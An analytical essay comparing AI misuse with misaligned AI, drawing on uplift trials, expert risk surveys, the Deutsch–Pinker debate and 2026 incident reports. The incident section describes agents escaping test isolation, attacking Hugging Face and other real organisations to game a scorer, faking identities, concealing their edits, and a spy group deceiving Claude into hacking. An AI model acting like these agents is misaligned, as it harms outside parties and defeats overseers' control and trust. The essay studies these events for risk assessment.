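An uplift trial measures how much an AI improves a willing person's performance, usually with the safeguards removed. In a test of misbehaviour, researchers give the AI an ordinary assignment and measure what it does that nobody asked for. The two can give different results for the same model. A model with an expert's knowledge of viruses might never act without instructions, and would then be dangerous only in the wrong hands, while one that often ignores its instructions might be too incompetent to do much damage.

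Neither result gives the probability of a catastrophe. Estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic from uplift would also require knowing how many people want to cause one, whether they could get the materials, how fast the disease would spread and how well everyone else would respond. Forecasters tried to estimate part of this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop much of the extra skill from leading to outbreaks. Most outbreaks also fall far short of a global catastrophe, let alone extinction.

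Similarly, Astra's 29.2 per cent measures how often it made unrequested attacks in a simulation that gave it the opportunity. It does not measure how often such opportunities arise in ordinary use, how often people would notice the attack in time, or whether the system could keep going after they tried to stop it. Blackmailing one executive also falls far short of taking power from humanity, which would require a system to keep evading or defeating people who knew about it and wanted to stop it.

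The laboratory trial is relevant to both uncontrolled AI and terrorists. Until robots can do the laboratory work, an AI that set out to make a pathogen would need people to do it. If it used novices, it would have to guide them through steps like those on which 144 of the 153 novices in the trial failed. It could recruit or deceive an expert instead, which is another reason to find out how much AI helps people with laboratory experience.

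## Real incidents of misuse and of AI acting without permission

In the simulated tests, no real person received a threat and no real company lost data. But since 2025, AI agents have broken into the computers of real companies and at least one government. Spies directed the agents in one campaign. In the other cases, developers or government testers were measuring their agents' abilities when the agents attacked outsiders without being asked to.

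### A spying campaign that AI mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

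People chose the targets and built the system that ran the attacks. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work because Anthropic trains it to refuse to help with such attacks. Claude then searched for valuable databases, found security weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and took usernames, passwords and a large amount of private data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

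If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included invented passwords or publicly available information presented as secret.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned the accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

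This case fits Deutsch's sentence about weapons and enemies well. A hostile organisation used a capable AI against its victims and got it to comply by lying to it. But spies want secrets and seldom want to destroy the countries they spy on, so the campaign is weak evidence of an existential danger. It is also only indirect evidence that AI arms small groups, because these attackers had a state behind them and the skill to build their own system, though Anthropic thinks less experienced and less well-funded attackers could now potentially do the same.

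Anthropic had also described "vibe hacking" operations earlier in 2025, in which people directed more of the work themselves than in the spying campaign, and it published another report on misuse in September 2026. Neither the spying campaign nor the break-ins of 2026 described below involved a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The spies' targets included chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic describes the theft of information, not an attempt to make a weapon. The laboratory trials with novices are therefore better evidence about the danger from such weapons.

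### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

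OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. In the test, named ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The exchange began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents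 were writing to one another. Another agent later assigned work to hundreds of others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

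Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had.

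To study their motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

| What the agent wanted | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Computers or login details that the group could share | 66 |
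| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI was also entitled to remove non-public information from their report. Still, the general conclusion about motive is probably right, because OpenAI also reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, though it puts more weight on their search for solutions.

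The agents' interest in shared computers and login details is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they did not put staying in operation above everything else. Some ended their own runs early, or risked breaking them, to gather information for the others. One that expected to fail anyway wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents apparently treated survival as a means to a better score, whether their own or another agent's.

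Many of the agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, which the group then dropped. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack joined it, and the investigators found none that tried to warn a human.

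The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and got login details for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after an agent left the first known message for other agents. An internal team had seen both such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not monitoring these tests that way.

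The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

### Three break-ins found in old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helps run the tests.

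The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos used login details from that company to get further into its systems. It had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
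- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the review.

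A break-in happened in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real company if it came across one.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal and the models had false information about where they were. This argument is persuasive for the model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real system. In two of its four runs, however, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

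### Fake identities in a government test

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AISI describes 122 runs of hacking tests on seven models, with the developers' protective filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions without permission against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything to reach these targets.

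The gravest case involved an agent that submitted malicious code to a piece of open-source software. It created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began. It stopped all the runs within an hour and has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI admits that the safety margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

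In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in folklore who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

In the AISI tests, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unauthorised actions, as did one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 combined runs, though some may have lacked the skill to do so. The nine Mythos runs were not independent, because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so they do not show that Mythos would behave this way in a fifth of all such tests.

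### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and obtained non-public statistics. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not see any personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address.

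OpenAI's agents took data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

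The government's response was not smooth either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra.

The known harm was small, but it is more troubling that the Australian government depended on the company responsible to tell it that a breach had happened.

| Case | Who intended harm? | What harm followed? | How did people notice? | Did they regain control? |
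|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Theft of private data and login details from a few organisations | Anthropic spotted suspicious use of its tool | The spies directed the AI until Anthropic banned their accounts |
| Hugging Face | No person, as far as anyone knows | Break-ins on dozens of servers and limited theft of private data | Hugging Face caught the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Yes, but only after agents had also taken over an OpenAI research cluster |
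| Anthropic's tests | No person | Stolen login details and access to real data | Anthropic searched its records | Yes, Anthropic stopped the tests |
| AISI's tests | No person | None found | Security staff saw unusual data transfers | Yes, within about an hour of the alert |
| Medicare portal | No person, according to OpenAI | Access to non-public statistics | OpenAI searched its records | No sign that the agent kept its access, but another Australian hack followed |

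### Neither enemies nor their weapons

Of these cases, only the spying campaign had an enemy behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were measuring hacking skill to guard against it, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

On present evidence, the agents broke into real systems to do well on a test, not out of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

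These agents broke the rules of their task to complete it, or to help other agents complete theirs. They were not rebels in Deutsch's sense, because they were not fighting for the freedom to choose their own aims. They were more like the wolf in his example, which finds a new way through a forest without having chosen what to hunt.

The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Deutsch's view that single-minded machines will be weak, because the agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws. He could answer that the agents were still narrow, since hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. But they damaged Hugging Face despite that mistake, which shows that a machine can harm others by skillfully pursuing a foolish plan.

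The incidents also give his warning about enemies some support. Agents that were able to break into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test could probably do the same on the orders of a criminal or a hostile state. OpenAI warns that as such abilities become more widely available, others may use them deliberately.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

A sceptic could explain much of what happened in 2026 as badly arranged tests and ordinary security failures. The testers had removed protections that the public would normally encounter. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic had given its models false information. At AISI, mistakes in the set-up led some agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the task.

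Several of the attacks were also unsophisticated. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and Kwon described the Medicare breach in similar terms. Ordinary precautions limited the damage in other cases. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code in the AISI case, and the public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

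But faulty tests do not explain everything. Agents in ExploitGym were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that they were going beyond it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. The models that behaved well in AISI's tests had the same internet access as Mythos 5.

OpenAI also traced part of the cause to training. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common, and training then reinforced the cheating. Carlsmith and others had warned about this kind of misalignment.

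I think the sceptic is right about how the agents reached real systems and wrong to treat that as the whole explanation. An open connection gives every agent the same opportunity, but only some used it to attack people.

Tighter isolation would solve the problem if only the tests were at fault, but if the models also tend to break rules when they are stuck, isolation has to work every time. If an agent attacked outsiders in one run out of 100, and better instructions made this 100 times rarer, there would still be about 100 attacks in every million runs.

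### Pauses, and the incidents nobody has reported

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. It also isolated the model mainly responsible for the attack. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and it said the work had caused significant delays and costs. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

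The developers did respond to a warning, as Deutsch and Carlsmith would expect, and gave something up to do so. But by then agents had been breaking into other people's systems for months, and the changes have not ended the break-ins. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The monitoring shortened the delay, which had been twelve weeks, but did not prevent the hack.

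The incidents also fall far short of an existential catastrophe. No investigator attributes a death to them. The agents ran on computers their testers controlled, so stopping a run ended that agent's part in an attack. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere. Nothing suggests that the agents could have resisted for long if people were determined to switch them off.

The known cases are probably neither complete nor representative. Companies usually find such incidents in their own files, and they decide what to disclose and when. OpenAI is still reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes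 both attacks and much less serious misbehaviour, so the 44 incidents are not all comparable to the one at Hugging Face.

METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the model's behaviour arose in training. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether OpenAI's new training removes the tendency to cheat or teaches models to hide it better. The Australian government is considering requiring companies to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule.

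## Expert rankings and forecasts

Researchers have asked specialists and forecasters how likely an event far worse than the 2026 break-ins by AI agents is, and whether it would more probably begin with a hostile person or with a machine. They asked for judgements because the break-ins and the historical record aren't enough to answer either question.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only dangers within their fields. For each danger, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late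 2030.

The experts considered two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as before and take no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm that the experts gave for five of the dangers, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Danger | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
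|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The 17 per cent for misaligned AI is a calculated figure: pragmatic measures lowered the original by 8 points, leaving 9 per cent. Both numbers are rounded, so the original could be anywhere from 16 to 18 per cent.

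The experts rated weapons above misalignment in both scenarios, but this is at most weak support for Deutsch. The gap is only about four points, while the interval for weapons alone is more than twelve points wide. The two figures also come from different but overlapping groups, the 84 experts who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and the 125 who claimed knowledge of misalignment.

The averages hide much disagreement. If 80 out of 100 experts gave a danger a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for dangers without historical precedent, such as misalignment. For cybercrime, by contrast, they had some past losses to judge from.

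### What the ranking leaves open

"Dangerous capabilities", the category with the highest figure in the table, covers AI that is good at tasks like deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with the category for weapons and cyberattacks, and that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. It also overlaps with misalignment, because a misaligned AI, as they describe it, may use dangerous capabilities to seek power. An expert who feared an AI takeover could have put that fear under either dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

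Even the weapons category is broader than Deutsch's enemies of civilization. It includes lone criminals with ordinary AI tools and governments that develop autonomous weapons, and many of those governments would say they were defending civilization.

The overlaps also make it wrong to add the figures together. In the scenario without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent if the 18 were independent, but could be little more than 21.5 per cent if the same few events caused all of them. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the numbers.

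A larger problem is that the top level, "catastrophic", includes harms far short of existential ones. Experts could use it for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some dangers already exceed that amount each year. An expert who expected cybercrime to get much worse could therefore give weapons and cyberattacks a high figure without expecting anyone to die.

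Estimates are much lower when a catastrophe is defined as killing more people. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Participants in those tournaments put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The newer study's figure of 21 per cent clearly refers to much smaller disasters, but the definition may not explain the whole gap because the participants also differed.

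In the table, pragmatic measures cut the figure for misalignment almost in half and the figure for weapons by about 43 per cent, so misalignment does not look much easier to reduce. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these measures short, so one expert may have had strict regulation in mind and another a few voluntary tests. In their comments on misalignment, several participants doubted that current approaches would be enough, and one expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount".

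Other participants questioned whether misalignment was a real danger. One wrote that no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals, which is close to Deutsch's position. But a system can pursue a goal that nobody wanted without inventing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face some months later did this when they tried to fool a scorer.

The experts gave their final answers before that attack and the other break-ins of 2026. Those incidents might have raised the figure for misalignment, because no person had ordered the agents to attack outsiders. They might also have raised the figure for weapons, because they showed how well AI can hack. Nobody can tell which effect would be stronger without asking the experts again.

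Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts which three of the 24 dangers most concerned them over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks, the danger closest to Deutsch's, came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent).

### Estimates of extinction and permanent ruin

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years from each of several causes. He put the risk at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, according to Fodor's (2020) *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, which challenges his reasoning about AI and pandemics.

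Ord estimates that AI beyond human control is three times as likely to ruin humanity's future as an engineered disease. If he is right, Deutsch has the order of the dangers wrong. Ord also attributes part of the pandemic risk to well-meaning scientists. Among the sources of extreme pandemics that worried him most was research that makes pathogens deadlier or easier to catch, because pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise.

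In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said which risks he thought had risen or fallen, but not by how much. He said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. Climate scientists had narrowed the range of plausible warming, which made the extreme cases less likely. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026. Ord still knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he expected the arsenals to grow.

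Ord's assessment of AI risk is mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents trained to win games, with no information about human values. Language models are trained on a great deal of human moral judgement, so the difficulty is now getting them to act on human values rather than teaching them what those values are. They are also not inherently agents. However, the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, which could tempt them to neglect safety. Ord also foresaw that people would probably turn language models into powerful agents, and they have now done so, which removes part of the reassurance.

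Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, because he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. Round numbers from a respected author are easy to repeat without the argument behind them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay that praises the book, warns that people could anchor on his estimates too strongly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put similar questions to many people at once. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, had them argue in teams over several months, and rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. These are the median answers from each group, next to Ord's figures:

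| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (unaligned AI only) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The figures in the first column are higher because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. But AI comes first in every column, whereas the Delphi experts, asked about smaller harms over five years, put weapons slightly ahead of misalignment. A plausible explanation is that criminals and states can already use AI to do a great deal of damage, but an attack that leaves nobody to rebuild probably needs something that continues to act after the initial strike. Still, the reversal proves little, because the surveys defined their categories differently and asked different people. A forecast of extinction from "AI"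 may also include cases in which a person uses AI as a weapon, unless the question excludes them.

The size of the disagreement is harder to dismiss. Specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times as likely. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The institute later arranged a longer debate between people who were very worried about AI and others who were not. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

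The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers several times, and 2,778 of them responded in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Respondents also rated how much concern particular scenarios deserved. About 73 per cent said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information worried the most people, and a powerful AI with badly set goals was not among the top five scenarios.

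These answers suggest that more AI researchers share Deutsch's worry about enemies than worry about rebellious machines. They don't show that researchers think enemies are more likely to end humanity, because people can be very concerned about something that is common but only moderately harmful. Another result from the same survey makes it risky to rely on the exact numbers. When AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents only about extinction or permanent loss of power caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for such an outcome from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

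The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, weighs the evidence on these dangers but does not rank them by probability. On misuse, it notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, it judges that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at some of them, including working without supervision, and it reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It treats help with weapons as the nearer problem, with firmer evidence, and loss of control as a possibility that depends on further progress. The report came out in February 2026, before the break-ins of that summer.

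### Deutsch and Pinker on probability

Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to ask for such numbers. In the dialogue hosted by Walker, he accepted that people expect things more or less strongly. But he said that putting a number on an expectation adds little, much as asking "Are you very sure?" adds little once someone has said they are sure. In his view, a person's figure for AI doom describes what is in that person's brain, while the real probability is "unknowable" because it depends on a vast number of forces that nobody knows about yet.

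He accepts the use of probability where a physical process is actually random, such as the one that determines which patients come to a doctor's surgery. A doctor in an area with many Brazilian immigrants could sensibly consider Zika more likely than a doctor elsewhere would. No such process produces human extinction, which depends on what people discover in the meantime.

Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen nuclear power, which is Deutsch's example, or nuclear weapons. A forecaster that year would have needed to know about fission, which nobody discovered until 1938, to estimate the chance that a single bomb would destroy a city within fifty years. Any estimate of the danger in 2100, or of the defence against it, has the same problem.

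Pinker replied that putting numbers on beliefs is a useful discipline. People who bet on their beliefs have a reason to be sober about them, and over many bets they profit or lose depending on how well their confidence matches the world. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that pundits and newspaper columnists predict worse than people who consciously put a number on their confidence and adjust it as news comes in. To estimate the chance of a terrorist attack, a good forecaster starts with the number of attacks in recent years and adjusts up or down.

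Deutsch thought instead that prediction markets and stock exchanges reward knowledge, not feelings of confidence. He once bought shares in Apple when everyone else expected the company to fail, because he thought he knew something they didn't. He doubted that betting improves anybody's thinking, since gamblers lose money all the time without changing their minds. He would also rather bet on explanations than on extrapolated trends. Pinker objected that in Tetlock's research, people with big ideas and clear ideologies did much worse than those who gathered all the data they could find. Deutsch replied that someone with a really good explanation of the economy would be making money from it instead of writing for a newspaper.

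Tetlock's findings are good evidence against Deutsch's broadest claim, that probabilities for single events are irrelevant unless the process is random. Some people forecast elections and terrorist attacks better than others, even though neither is a random process, and stating forecasts as numerical probabilities makes it possible to identify the better forecasters.

But the findings are hard to apply to extinction. Tetlock could score his forecasters because they answered many questions whose outcomes became known, often within a year or so. A forecast of extinction by 2100 has no known outcome yet, and if it comes true, nobody will be left to score it or settle a bet on it. Pinker himself wasn't sure anyone had a basis for a number for AI. He said assigning one may be unreasonable where people have "spectacular ignorance" and are in effect picking numbers at random.

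Some of the tournament's short-term questions about AI now have answers, and these favour Deutsch's view that new knowledge is hard to predict. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about biology, expecting AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did in the trial with 153 people. Because they underestimated AI in one field and overestimated it in the other, raising or lowering all their estimates would not correct them.

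### What the surveys are worth if Deutsch is right

The estimates may show only what the experts believe, but they also show that the experts agree on very little, so neither side can claim that the experts have settled the matter. Anyone who quotes the 21 per cent for weapons in support of Deutsch has to ignore Ord and the tournament, and anyone who quotes Ord has to ignore how far the superforecasters' estimates are from his.

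The surveys also include experts' reasons, and Deutsch has no objection to those. Saeri and colleagues published many of their experts' comments. One expert argues that power will stay concentrated because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it. Another expects dangerous abilities to emerge as developers make systems larger, which would make those abilities hard to predict. A good explanation is worth more than an average of many guesses, and readers can criticise these explanations without accepting any of the percentages.

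But Deutsch's objection also applies to his own comparisons. He has called a slave revolt the most plausible AGI catastrophe, which is a judgement about how likely unique events are. If the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is unknowable, he can't know that it is small. To dismiss the danger, he needs to explain why such a machine could not exist or could not do much harm. His theory of creativity is meant to provide that explanation, so his case depends on the theory and is no stronger because the forecasts are weak.

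People also have to make decisions whether or not they put a number on the risk. A government that pays for checks on orders of synthetic DNA but spends nothing on containing AI agents has in effect judged that the first problem deserves its money more. Deutsch fears that even a tiny probability of losing humanity would justify any sacrifice, because the loss counts as infinitely bad. That conclusion comes from treating the loss as infinite, not from using probabilities. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which would justify a serious effort but not giving up everything else. The figure would be much larger for anyone who also counts future generations.

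Forecasting would be most useful for questions that can be checked soon. Forecasters could estimate how many unauthorised break-ins AI developers will report next year, or how many novices would succeed if researchers repeated the laboratory trial with current models. Their record on such questions would show whose understanding of AI and its misuse is accurate, which Deutsch and Pinker both consider worth knowing. It wouldn't establish the probability of extinction.
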